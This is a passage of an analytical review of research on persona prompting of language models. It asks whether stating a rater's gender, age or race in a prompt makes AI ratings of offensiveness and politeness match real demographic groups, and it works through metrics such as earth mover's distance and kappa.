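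The last two columns of the table test this argument, and it fails for offensiveness. Both GPT-4o's and Claude's average ratings vary more between star signs than between age groups. GPT-4o's average is 0.29 for both non-binary personas and people born under Cancer. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a range of 0.05 to 0.07 points across twelve groups of this size, so neither the zodiac range of 0.08 nor the difference of 0.02 between men and women needs a special explanation.

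The argument holds for Claude on politeness. Claude's average ratings for the ten age groups span 0.10 points, compared with about 0.04 expected by chance for groups of that size, and they rise almost steadily with age. The averages for personas over 60 are also higher than Claude's average for any placebo trait value.

This result still doesn't show that the persona's stated age caused the change. Each persona described a real annotator and stated five traits at once, so the older personas were also more often retired. Claude's average change was 0.25 for retired personas and 0.16 for students, almost the same gap as between the oldest and youngest groups. To separate age from retirement, Schäfer and colleagues would have needed to change one trait at a time or fit a regression like the one in their first analysis.

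The results also don't show which way the ratings moved. Suppose a persona changes two ratings out of ten by one step each. The average absolute difference is 0.2 whichever way they move, but the mean rating rises by 0.2 if both go up and stays the same if one goes up and the other goes down. Schäfer and colleagues write that Claude shows "increased sensitivity to politeness" when it answers as an older person, but their figures don't show whether older personas rated the emails as more polite, as older annotators did, or less polite.

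Another weakness of absolute differences is that noise always makes them larger. Schäfer and colleagues ran each experiment only once, with the models' default settings, so random variation between runs probably accounts for some of the 0.18 for male personas. They could have measured how much by running the baseline prompt a second time. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency-room triage, includes such a check, in which the researchers ran 500 patient descriptions through the same model twice. Variation between runs raises the averages for all ages alike, so it can't explain Claude's age trend.

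Schäfer and colleagues also report no significance tests for the second analysis. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) propose a test that would suit it in *Compared to What?*. Changing the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of the answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, while rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%. They varied the gender of the person described rather than the rater, but both studies need to separate the effect of gender from the effect of changing the prompt at all.

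For each text, their test subtracts the change caused by a harmless edit from the change caused by the edit of interest, then checks whether the average difference is above zero. If we treat the placebo persona as the harmless edit, this average is negative in three of the four rows above. Only Claude's politeness ratings, with an average of about 0.02, could pass.

A test like this can still detect real effects. Yang and colleagues found a clear gender bias when they applied the method to a task in which models guess people's occupations from short biographies. When they reanalyzed a study of how changes to patients' gender and style of language affect treatment decisions, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Measures that keep the direction of a change were especially useful for detecting real effects, because random increases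 and decreases cancel out and leave any small, consistent shift.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) tested newer models and measured the direction of age's effect. It assigned the persona's traits at random, which separates age from the other traits. A difference of 15.7 years in the persona's age changed moral ratings by at most 0.22 points, and usually by less than 0.10. The effect may be small partly because the ratings had little room to rise, since between 45% and 71% of the models' responses gave the maximum of 6 on all three questions in one set.

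### Whether a descriptor improves the match

Schäfer and colleagues measured how much a persona changed the ratings, but not whether it brought them closer to people's ratings. Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested the latter on the same dataset in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*. They used nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They did not test age, and each prompt gave only one trait, either a gender (man or woman) or an ethnic group (Asian, Black or white).

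The main prompt asked the model how a woman would rate the text, instead of telling it to be a woman. The prediction error was the distance between each answer and the average rating that members of the named group had given that text. A useful descriptor, such as "woman", should make this error smaller.

With nine models, two tasks and two genders, there are 36 comparisons:

| Task and descriptor | Error fell | No significant change | Error rose |
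| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensiveness, man | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Offensiveness, woman | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Politeness, man | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Politeness, woman | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Naming a gender in the prompt improved the match with human ratings in a third of the comparisons, worsened it in another third and made no significant difference in the rest. When the prompt mentioned a man, GPT-4 matched men's offensiveness ratings better but their politeness ratings worse. Someone planning to use such a prompt could not have known in advance what effect it would have.

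Even the improvements probably don't show that the models understood how women and men differ. The largest was in Tulu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, whose error on offensiveness fell by 0.265 for women and 0.176 for men. But women rated the comments 1.893 on average and men 1.880, and a gap of 0.013 leaves little for a descriptor to correct, though the two groups may differ more on individual comments. More likely, mentioning any kind of person moved Tulu's ratings closer to people's in general. Sun and colleagues could have checked this by comparing the model's answers for women with men's ratings, or by adding a placebo persona, but they report neither.

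GPT-3.5 refused to rate some comments. It gave no usable offensiveness rating for 1.3% of comments at baseline, 4.0% when the prompt mentioned a man and 16.9% when it mentioned a woman. If it refused mainly on the harshest comments, its error for women was measured on an easier set of comments. GPT-4 always gave a usable rating.

The effect of prompt wording is also uncertain. Sun and colleagues tried three wordings on four of the models and found little difference, but only for prompts that named no group. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) found that wording strongly affected the results of persona prompts.

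### Where the two studies agree

The studies largely agree about whom the models match by default. On offensiveness, Schäfer and colleagues found no significant gender gap in either model, and Sun and colleagues found one in only one of nine models. On politeness, Sun and colleagues found that five models' ratings were significantly closer to women's, by 0.02 to 0.07 points. Schäfer and colleagues' estimate of 0.05 is similar but wasn't significant. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they allowed for individual annotators' rating habits in their regression, which gives their estimate a larger but more realistic margin of error, since each person rated 50 texts.

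Both studies also found that the models' ratings were further from Black annotators' ratings than from white annotators' in most comparisons. Sun and colleagues found that most models were also further from Asian annotators than from white ones on both tasks, but Schäfer and colleagues found no significant gap. The difference may come from Sun and colleagues' use of group averages. An average for white annotators typically combined about five to seven people's ratings, while one for Asian annotators often came from a single person. A single person's rating is usually further from any prediction than an average is. Comparisons between men and women largely avoid this problem because the two groups are about the same size.

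A persona can change a model's ratings systematically without making them more accurate. Schäfer and colleagues, who say that persona prompts influence ratings in a structured way, and Sun and colleagues, who say that the prompts don't reliably work, could therefore both be right. Each of Schäfer and colleagues' personas described a real annotator, so they could have checked whether the persona brought the model's rating closer to that person's own, but they report only the size of the change. Occhipinti and colleagues later compared 23 models' ratings, with and without a persona, to those of the group that the persona named.

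## Twenty-three AI judges compared with the groups they were told to represent

A model can match a group's average rating while understating how much its members disagree, so Occhipinti and colleagues compared the spread of each group's ratings with the probabilities 23 models gave each possible answer. Personas improved the match in ten of eleven base models. In instruction-tuned models they made almost no difference on average, but telling these models to answer as a woman made their offensiveness ratings less like real women's.

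### The ratings, the personas and the models

The human ratings come from DEMO, a collection in which Orlikowski and colleagues merged five older datasets and sorted the annotators into shared categories of gender, age, race and education. Occhipinti and colleagues used the three DEMO tasks with a five-point scale. Two of these, offensiveness and politeness, come from the POPQUORN dataset.

| Task | Texts | Judgments | Annotators | Judgments per text |
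| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,992 | 11,355 | 237 | 5.7 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 12,489 | 251 | 8.3 |
| Politeness of work emails | 3,718 | 23,896 | 483 | 6.4 |

The researchers give the total as 43,402 judgments by 971 annotators, although the three rows add up to 47,740. They left out a task on chatbot safety, which has only three answer categories, and one on sentiment, whose annotators were all over 50. They also dropped groups with too few annotators, which left men and women, eight age brackets from 18–24 to 60–69, three racial groups and three levels of education. Each persona stated one or two of these traits, because a persona with more would have matched too few annotators.

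All 23 models are open-weight (anyone can download them) and have between 4 and 70 billion parameters. They belong to five families: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. Twenty-two form eleven pairs, each with a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The two models in a pair share their original training, so a difference between them probably comes from the later training or from the chat format, which only the instruction-tuned models received.

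The researchers used the prompt format of Orlikowski and colleagues and read the probabilities of the five letters. These letters accounted for at least 99.7% of the probability in every instruction-tuned model, so evasion was rare, though they did not compare the probabilities with written answers.

### From two sets of ratings to one score

The earth mover's distance (EMD) treats each set of ratings as a row of five heaps of earth, one for each option from A to E, with each heap as large as that option's share of the ratings. The EMD between two sets is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the number of steps it moves. If all the earth has to move from A to B, the EMD is 1, and if it all has to move from A to E, the EMD is 4. A measure that ignored the order of the options would count both errors as equally bad.

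The calculation uses running totals. If one row has more earth than the other to the left of a boundary between two options, the surplus has to cross that boundary. The distance is therefore the sum of the surpluses at the four boundaries:

EMD(p, q) = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|, for k = 1 to 4

Here p is the model's distribution, q is the group's, and P(k) and Q(k) are the shares that fall on the first k options. Since the largest possible distance is 4, the score s = 1 − EMD/4 runs from 0, when the two sets sit at opposite ends of the scale, to 1, when they are identical. Occhipinti and colleagues took this score from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a study of survey answers. The effect of a persona is the change in the score when both predictions face the same group:

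Δs = s(persona, group) − s(baseline, group)

A positive Δs means that the persona moved the model toward the group, and a negative one that it moved the model away.

The worked example is a profane Reddit comment that attacks male politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, from A (not at all) to E (very). The rows for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters show its probabilities.

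| Source | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Llama, baseline | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Llama, man persona | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Llama, woman persona | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

The men's running totals are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1, and the man persona's are 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99. The differences are 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01, which add up to 0.35, so s = 1 − 0.35/4 = 0.91. The baseline's running totals are 0, 0.07, 0.47 and 0.99. Their differences from the men's totals add up to 0.97, so the baseline's score is 0.76 and Δs is about +0.155.

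The women's running totals are 0.50, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.75, and the woman persona's distance from them is 0.34 + 0.47 + 0.24 + 0.25 = 1.30. That gives a score of 0.675, which the paper lists as 0.67. The baseline has a distance of 1.45 and a score of 0.638, so Δs is about +0.04. Both personas count as improvements over the baseline.

Scoring each prediction against the other gender as well gives a less flattering picture:

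| Prediction | Score with men | Score with women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.758 | 0.638 |
| Man persona | 0.913 | 0.798 |
| Woman persona | 0.670 | 0.675 |

The man persona matched the women better than the woman persona did. With the word "woman" in the prompt, Llama put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", perhaps because its training text suggests that women would agree with the comment. Two of the four women chose that answer, but another found the comment very offensive. Eight ratings of one comment are too few to generalize about Llama, but they show that a persona can have a positive Δs without capturing what is particular to its group.

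### Women, men and the size of the shift

Δs measures the match, but not whether the model moved by the right amount. To test that, Occhipinti and colleagues converted the five options to numbers from 0 to 1, with 0.25 between adjacent options. They then compared the shift in the model's rating when the prompt names a group with the gap between that group's mean rating and the mean of all human raters. If the persona worked as intended, the shift and the gap would be about equal.

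| Task and group | Real difference from all raters | Shift, base models | Shift, instruction-tuned models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensiveness, men | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, men | +0.005 | +0.027 | +0.020 |
| Politeness, women | +0.001 | +0.029 | +0.009 |
| Intimacy, men | −0.018 | −0.047 | −0.005 |
| Intimacy, women | +0.011 | −0.039 | +0.009 |

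The woman persona raised the instruction-tuned models' offensiveness ratings by about a sixth of a step and lowered their match with women by 0.035. The man persona hardly changed their ratings. As a result, these models rated the comments 0.043 higher with the woman persona than with the man persona. Real women rated the comments 0.003 lower than men did, so the difference in the models' ratings is a stereotype.

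With the baseline prompt, the models matched women and men about equally well, with an average gap below 0.01, so the loss came from the persona.

Occhipinti and colleagues are too strict when they write that a faithful model told to answer as a woman would not change its offensiveness ratings at all. Women could find some comments more offensive than men do and others less, and still have the same average, so a faithful model could change many individual ratings as long as the increases and decreases canceled out. The instruction-tuned models fail this milder test too, because their average rose and their comment-by-comment match got worse.

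The models did better on intimacy, the only one of the three tasks with a noticeable gender difference among human raters. Women rated the tweets 0.029 more intimate than men did, and the instruction-tuned models reproduced the direction and about half the size, with a difference of 0.014 between the two personas. On politeness, they rated the emails 0.011 lower as women than as men, while the real difference was 0.004 in the same direction. The gender difference the models invented for offensiveness therefore does not extend to every kind of rating.

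A persona can also exaggerate a real difference. Black annotators rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than the general mean, while the Black persona raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080, about 1.5 times as much. This exaggeration alone would not have worsened the match with Black annotators, because a model that started at the general mean would have moved from 0.052 below their mean to 0.028 above it. But the match fell by 0.074, so the models' offensiveness ratings were most likely already too high without the persona.

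### No clear effect of age

For instruction-tuned models, none of the eight age brackets had an effect on the match that the researchers could distinguish from zero. This is more surprising than a null result for gender would have been, because people's ratings on this task differ by age. Pei and Jurgens found a gap of about 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, between people aged 60 to 64 and the youngest group, which is larger than the gap between Black annotators and the general mean.

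Without a persona, most instruction-tuned models matched the youngest bracket best, although the closest bracket varied by task. In the earlier placebo experiments, GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings were also further from those of older annotators than from those of younger ones. Naming an older age in the prompt could therefore have improved the match with older annotators, but it did not.

Occhipinti and colleagues don't report the rating shifts for age personas, so several explanations remain possible. The models may have ignored the age, or their ratings may have moved closer to the group's on some texts and further away on others. Differences between models are another possible explanation, because the researchers calculated the uncertainty by resampling models. The human ratings are also sparse. Comments have an average of 8.3 judgments each, or about one for each of the eight age brackets,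 and the emails and tweets have fewer.

### Why the average effect is close to zero

Personas improved the match in five of the twelve instruction-tuned models, worsened it in five and left it unchanged in two. These gains and losses offset each other in two ways, so personas appear to have no effect when the results are averaged over all twelve models.

The effects of the personas offset each other between groups and between tasks. Over the three tasks together, the match with men improved slightly and the match with women got worse. The average effect was below 0.01 on politeness and intimacy but −0.011 on offensiveness, where the larger Ministral model lost 0.080. A company that checked only the personas' average effect would miss that they made its moderation tool worse at representing women.

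The gains for men depend on the prompt's wording, but the loss for women appeared with both wordings. Occhipinti and colleagues also tried an interview format, in which the prompt presents the traits as the model's own answer to an interviewer. With that format, all sixteen groups lost on average in the instruction-tuned models, including men and every age bracket. Their conclusion that personas help majority groups and hurt minority groups therefore depends on the first wording.

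Across all combinations of model and persona, the shift in offensiveness ratings had a correlation of −0.93 with Δs, so the more a persona raised the ratings, the more it worsened the match. The size and direction of the shift account for about 86% of the variation in Δs (0.93² ≈ 0.86). The correlation was almost the same, −0.92, among models given the same persona, so it doesn't merely reflect differences between personas, such as woman and man.

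This implies that you can predict whether a persona will help on offensiveness from which way it pushes the ratings and whether they were too high to begin with. Knowing how the group really judges adds little. The pattern is reversed for politeness, where the models' baseline ratings were far too low, averaging 0.38 against 0.58 for people. Raising them improved the match (a correlation of +0.75), even though only 5 of the 11 gender and race personas moved the ratings in the direction of their group's real difference.

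A strong correlation is partly built into the measure. If a model's ratings of a text are higher than the group's all along the scale, so that the running totals never cross, the EMD equals the distance between the two means. On the scale from 0 to 1, raising the ratings by 0.039 then lowers s by 0.039. The observed loss for women was 0.035, close to this limit. The correlation alone therefore can't prove that personas contain no information about their groups. The comparison with real group differences is better evidence because it doesn't depend on where a model's ratings started.

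### Whether base models really take a group's view

Base models did much better. Personas improved the match in ten of the eleven, by 0.014 on average. The average effect was positive for all sixteen groups, including every age bracket. The average effect also stayed positive with the interview format.

Base models spread their probability almost evenly over the five options, and a flat distribution overlaps a little with any set of ratings, so their scores might reflect guessing. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model's most likely answer was the group's most common one, which a flat distribution can't improve. By this measure, the average gain rose to 0.032 and ten of eleven models still improved, so the personas changed which answer was most likely.

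On the favorable reading, base models have learned from text by all sorts of people how those people differ, and instruction tuning damages this ability by training the model toward one good answer. Other experiments make this plausible. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on tasks such as predicting a person's answers from examples of earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. The pattern reversed on eight ordinary capability tests, so instruction tuning hadn't made the models worse at learning from examples in general.

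In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) had base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models estimate what share of women would call a comment toxic. The average error in one direction was 0.009 for the base version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters and 0.098 for the instruction-tuned version. For the largest Ministral model, it rose from 0.017 to 0.092. The instruction-tuned models gave far more consistent answers despite this larger error. Amin and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models err on the side of caution, though their comparison can't establish the cause.

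In Occhipinti and colleagues' data, the best evidence for the favorable reading concerns race. Black annotators rated the comments 0.070 more offensive than white annotators did. The gap between Black and white personas was 0.075 in base models, which nearly matches the human gap, and 0.106 in instruction-tuned models.

For gender, the gains look more like a general correction. Without a persona, the base models rated offensiveness too high. The man persona lowered their ratings by 0.044 and the woman persona by 0.026. Both changes brought the ratings closer to people's, although neither men nor women rate below the general mean. The remaining gender difference was wrong, with the base models rating the comments 0.018 higher as women than as men. On intimacy, women actually gave ratings 0.029 higher than men did, but the base models' gap was only 0.008, smaller than that of the instruction-tuned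 models.

Counting most likely answers doesn't rule out a general correction either. Women and men often share the same most common answer to a comment, so a model that gets better at predicting people in general will score better for both. Occhipinti and colleagues could have settled this by scoring the woman persona against men's ratings, as in the table for the Llama example, or by adding a placebo persona.

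A newer study comes close to this test, but doesn't use matched base models. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate separately how people in general would see a text and whether a particular annotator would deviate from that. The first estimate became more accurate when the prompt described the annotator's background, even though it shouldn't depend on who the annotator is. Models rarely produced informative estimates of the deviation when the prompt stated the background without asking them to reason about it.

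Their error figures support the same conclusion. In nine models prompted without extra training, adding the annotator's background reduced the squared error from 0.263 to 0.230 for group averages, and from 0.191 to 0.132 for the average of all annotators. Real group differences cancel out in an average over everyone, so knowing them can't explain why the error fell more there. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger drop to individual quirks, which average out in larger groups. But under their formula, the quirks add the same error with or without the background information, so they don't affect the reduction.

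The gains in base models are also too small to be of much practical use. Without a persona, the instruction-tuned models scored 0.077 higher on average than the base models, more than five times the gain from a persona. For ratings that resemble women's, an instruction-tuned model with no persona would be a better choice than a base model told to answer as a woman.

### Few raters, one language and no closed models

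Having so few annotators adds noise and can also make the score favor the wrong prediction. Suppose 60% of a group would answer B and 40% would answer D, but the dataset contains only one rating from that group. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has an expected distance of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.96 from that rating. A model that assigns all the probability to B gets a better score, with an expected distance of 0.4 × 2 = 0.80. With one annotator per text, the measure therefore favors flattening, the fault that comparing distributions is supposed to detect.

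The problem is worst for age brackets and for personas with two traits. It should be much milder for gender, where each Reddit comment has about four ratings from each group. The problem may also help explain why instruction-tuned models, which concentrate their probability on one or two answers, scored so well without a persona. Sorensen and colleagues compared the same kinds of models with full answer distributions, mostly from people, using a measure that penalizes overconfidence more heavily. The base models were closer to those distributions in 20 of 21 comparisons.

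Occhipinti and colleagues checked for some of these problems. When they kept only one randomly chosen rating per group and text, most of the differences in how well base models matched different groups shrank, which suggests that unequal numbers of annotators had caused them. The effects of the personas barely changed when they resampled annotators as well as models. Both predictions in a Δs are compared with the same human ratings, which removes part of the noise.

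The texts are all in English, and as Orlikowski and colleagues note, all the annotators in DEMO live in the United States. Women elsewhere may differ from men more, or in another direction, in what they find offensive. The study also tested no closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and by late 2026 the leading ones were far more capable than any of the 23. Size alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Among the instruction-tuned models, larger ones matched people better overall, but across all 23 the effect of a persona was unrelated to size (a correlation of 0.016). A model can get better at judging texts overall and still be no better at predicting how one group's judgments differ from everyone else's.

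Amin and colleagues' main experiment tests closed models and has many more raters. About 54 women and 54 men in the United States gave their own ratings of each of 120 comments. The models had to estimate what percentage of each group would call the comment toxic. A single estimate from a good model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

A model can do well on that test by knowing how people in general react, so Amin and colleagues also checked whether it could predict which comments women and men disagreed on. For each comment, they subtracted the men's percentage from the women's and compared this difference with the model's prediction. The best correlation was 0.34, from GPT-5.1 with a medium amount of reasoning. People who estimated the views of their own gender reached 0.27, and people who estimated those of the other gender reached 0.35, with no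 significant difference between humans and models. Some models therefore have modest knowledge of where women and men disagree. Amin and colleagues asked the models directly for percentages instead of telling them to be a woman.

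## How the persona is worded and how many attributes it carries

To simulate a woman's rating, a researcher can tell a model to be a woman, as Occhipinti and colleagues did, or ask it what women would say, as Amin and colleagues did. The prompt can give only her gender, or also her age, occupation and religion. These choices can change the result. When Occhipinti and colleagues presented the traits as interview answers, the small gain their instruction-tuned models had shown for men became a loss.

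*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, an early large test, covered 17 models, all now obsolete, and seven datasets that people had labeled for toxicity, hate speech, sentiment or stance. Each persona gave a gender, race, age group, level of education and political leaning. The personas changed more than 80% of one small model's labels on one dataset, and raised accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. But no text's label changed in every model, and the results varied widely with the prompt's wording. Five datasets had no usable information about their annotators, so the researchers borrowed profiles from people who had labeled other texts. On those five, a changed label shows that the persona affected the model's output, but not that the output moved toward the right group's view.

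### Nine ways to introduce the same person

Lutz and colleagues experimented with the phrasing of persona prompts. They collected prompts from 47 papers and found that researchers introduce a persona in three formats. Some address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some use the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and some present an interview in which the persona has already answered questions about her gender and ethnicity. Researchers signal identity in three ways: with a plain description ("a Hispanic woman"), with a category and a value ("a person of gender 'female'"), or with only a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). Combining the formats and signals gives nine types of prompt.

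Five instruction-tuned models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios as members of 15 groups, made up of women, men and non-binary people from each of five racial or ethnic groups. The personas had no stated age. To measure stereotyping, the researchers counted marked words, which appear significantly more often in one group's texts than in a reference group's. The most frequent ones for non-binary personas included "gender" and "identity", while those for white men included "beer" and "outdoor". They also measured flattening by how much a group's texts differed from each other in meaning.

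Names and interviews produced the fewest marked words in all five models and spread them more evenly over the groups. In the largest model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, asking for a self-description with a direct prompt and a plain description gave a standard deviation between groups of about 14 marked words. Using a name instead lowered it by 5.9, an interview by 5.3 and category labels by 3.7. Switching from "You are" to "Think of" made no significant difference in any model.

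Wording had its most visible effect on Hispanic personas. Although every prompt was in English, one OLMo 2 model wrote 98.8% of these personas' self-descriptions in another language after prompts like "Think of a Hispanic woman". With interview-style prompts, it wrote all of them in English.

A name may reduce stereotyping simply because it tells the model less about the person. Models occasionally mistook surnames common among Black Americans for French ones, and described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. Lutz and colleagues also treat differences between the groups' self-descriptions as a fault, without comparing those descriptions to what real people write about themselves.

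Their survey test is more informative because it has human answers for comparison. The models answered 100 opinion questions, and the researchers measured how far their answers were from the real group's, using the same earth mover's distance as Occhipinti and colleagues but on a different scale. In the best model, the smaller OLMo 2, switching from a direct prompt to an interview reduced the distance from 0.14 to 0.12 for both plain descriptions and category labels. With names, the distance was 0.14 in every format. Lutz and colleagues recommend both names and interviews, but these figures support only interviews for matching a group's opinions. Interviews may not help with other tasks, given the losses with that format in Occhipinti and colleagues' study.

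### One user, six cues

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested whether findings about gender or age hold when the model is given a different cue to the trait, which here belongs to the user rather than the rater. They gave the user's name or stated the trait outright, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot's operator writes before the conversation. The other two cues were earlier conversations, one set by real people from the group and the other generated by language models.

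Their example is a yes-or-no health question for Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. Without any cue, the model answered yes.

| Cue | Woman | Non-binary person | Man |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender stated in the system prompt | No | Yes | No |
| Gender stated by the user | No | No | No |
| Name in the system prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Name given by the user | No | No | Yes |
| Earlier conversation, real or generated | Yes | Yes | Yes |

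The gender difference a researcher finds depends on how the persona is presented. If the researcher uses names, the model appears to treat men differently. If the system prompt states the gender, non-binary people appear to be the exception. A researcher who uses conversations finds no gender difference.

The full experiment used seven models and 1,666 questions, such as whether to see a doctor, whether a medical claim is true and who is to blame in a quarrel. It tested for differences between groups in 24 combinations of eight tasks and three traits (gender, age and race). Names in the system prompt produced a significant difference in 1 of the 24, real conversations in 9, and traits stated by the user in 20. Another cue showed exactly the same pattern as real conversations in only two of those nine cases.

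Despite this, the answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. Both results can hold because a correlation mostly reflects which questions tend to get a yes, whoever asks them. Suppose three health questions get a yes 10%, 50% and 90% of the time with one cue, and 20%, 60% and 100% with another. The correlation is perfect, but the second cue raises every rate by ten percentage points. If it does so only for older users, it creates an age difference that the correlation doesn't show.

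The models advised older users to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often than younger users, and recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for them, but only when the prompt explicitly stated their age. Results for non-binary users differed from those for women, men or both in six of the eight tasks, mainly when the prompt stated the user's gender or included a real conversation. No such difference appeared when the prompt used names, but the researchers had to use unisex names, which don't identify anyone as non-binary.

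Weeber and colleagues consider real conversations the most realistic cue, and they warn that explicit statements may exaggerate how much a chatbot adapts to its users. But each persona had only five conversations, and the researchers did not control their topics. If one of the five women had discussed a heated political topic, that could have changed the answers to many later questions, and the change would have appeared in the statistical test as an effect of gender. Explicit statements avoid this problem because their wording differs between groups only in the trait.

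Generated conversations and names given by the user moved the answers furthest from the baseline, more than explicit statements did. Similarly, placebo personas moved offensiveness ratings more than demographic personas did.

### Adding an age or a gender

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) varied the number of attributes in the persona. It used five datasets that record five to nine attributes for each person and tried every combination of them, up to 511 for a single dataset. The five models tested have only 3 to 12 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

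Four of the tasks use five-point scales, and for these the researchers measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa. It corrects for chance as Krippendorff's alpha does, but squares the distance between two ratings so that large errors count for more:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O(i, j) / Σ (i − j)² E(i, j)

O(i, j) is the share of texts that the person rated i and the model rated j. E(i, j) is the share expected if the person and the model each gave every rating as often as they actually did, but assigned the ratings to texts at random. As with alpha, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

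Suppose a person rates four comments 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a model rates them 1, 3, 4 and 4. The squared differences are 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Pairing each of the person's ratings with each of the model's gives an average squared difference of 4, so kappa is 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875. If the model had swapped its first two ratings, kappa would be 0.625. Kappa also falls when a model puts the comments in the right order but rates them all too high. For example, if the person's ratings are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the model's are 2, 3, 4 and 5, kappa is 0.71.

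The table shows what happened in the five models when the prompt gave only an age or only a gender.

| Task | Age: fell / no significant change / rose | Gender: fell / no significant change / rose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensiveness | 4 / 1 / 0 | 3 / 2 / 0 |
| Politeness | 4 / 1 / 0 | 3 / 1 / 1 |
| Toxicity | 3 / 2 / 0 | 3 / 2 / 0 |
| Sentiment | 3 / 2 / 0 | 1 / 4 / 0 |
| Total | 14 / 6 / 0 | 10 / 9 / 1 |

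Adding an age never significantly improved agreement with the annotators, and adding a gender did so only for Gemma on politeness. The offensiveness and politeness ratings come from POPQUORN and vary with the annotator's age, so an accurate age persona could have improved agreement on them.

The stated age or gender may not explain all of the change in ratings, because the task also changed. In the baseline, the model had to rate the text, but with a persona it had to say how a certain person would rate it. The study has no control prompt about how "a person" with no stated traits would rate the text, so it can't separate the effect of the new task from the effect of age or gender.

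The offensiveness results suggest that the persona prompts raised some models' ratings. Adding an age lowered Gemma's kappa from 0.248 to 0.152 and its share of exact matches with people's ratings from 22% to 12%. People chose the lowest label, "not offensive at all", for 58% of their ratings. Even if all of Gemma's exact matches with the age added were on that label, it matched only about a fifth of those ratings, so it must have rated most of these comments as at least barely offensive.

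Attributes that helped often had the opposite effect. On toxicity, stating whether the rater was heterosexual, bisexual or homosexual raised Qwen's kappa from 0.157 to 0.246 and its exact matches from 21% to 39%. Over half of the human labels were "not at all toxic", so a model could have achieved much of this gain by lowering all its ratings. Kamruzzaman and colleagues do not test this by scoring the personas against other groups' ratings.

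The study's most impressive result for age is on the fifth task, in which a model names one of seven emotions. Adding an age raised Mistral's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points, from 48.3% to 61.1%. But adding a gender raised it to 60.7%, and religion, the least useful attribute, raised it to 56.2%, so most of the gain probably came from the change in the question. In Gemma, which started at 72.6%, every attribute lowered accuracy, and age lowered it by 3.9 points. The people in this dataset were all between 18 and 35, so even a real benefit would not be evidence about older personas.

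### Can the human ratings predict which attributes help?

Kamruzzaman and colleagues found no sign that the attributes that most strongly affect people's ratings are the best ones to put in a prompt. They calculated 25 correlations, one for each combination of model and task, between an attribute's influence on people's ratings and the model's agreement when the prompt included that attribute, and none was significant.

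Kamruzzaman and colleagues propose an additional measure, directional coherence. They trained a simple classifier to predict people's ratings from the words in a text, with separate word weights for each group, and then correlated the groups' weights. The score is positive if the weights tend to rise and fall together and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions. Gender had a negative score on every task, from −0.05 for politeness to −0.63 for sentiment, while age always had a positive one. They argue that a gender persona is unlikely to work if women and men react to words in opposite ways.

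This argument is hard to accept because each prompt names only one gender and doesn't have to fit both. Knowing the rater's gender would be useless if women and men reacted to every word the same way.

The negative scores may also be partly an artifact of the measure. The classifier gives each word a weight shared by all raters, then adds a weight for each group. If an insult has a shared weight of 3, and the classifier adds 0.5 for women and −0.5 for men, both groups find it offensive, but the measure counts them as opposed. Attributes that divide people mainly into two groups are especially likely to produce such opposite weights. The three attributes of this kind (gender, parenthood and Hispanic origin) had negative scores wherever they appeared.

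The measure's prediction is also wrong for sentiment, where gender had the lowest score in the whole study but was the best single attribute, or tied for best, in four of the five models.

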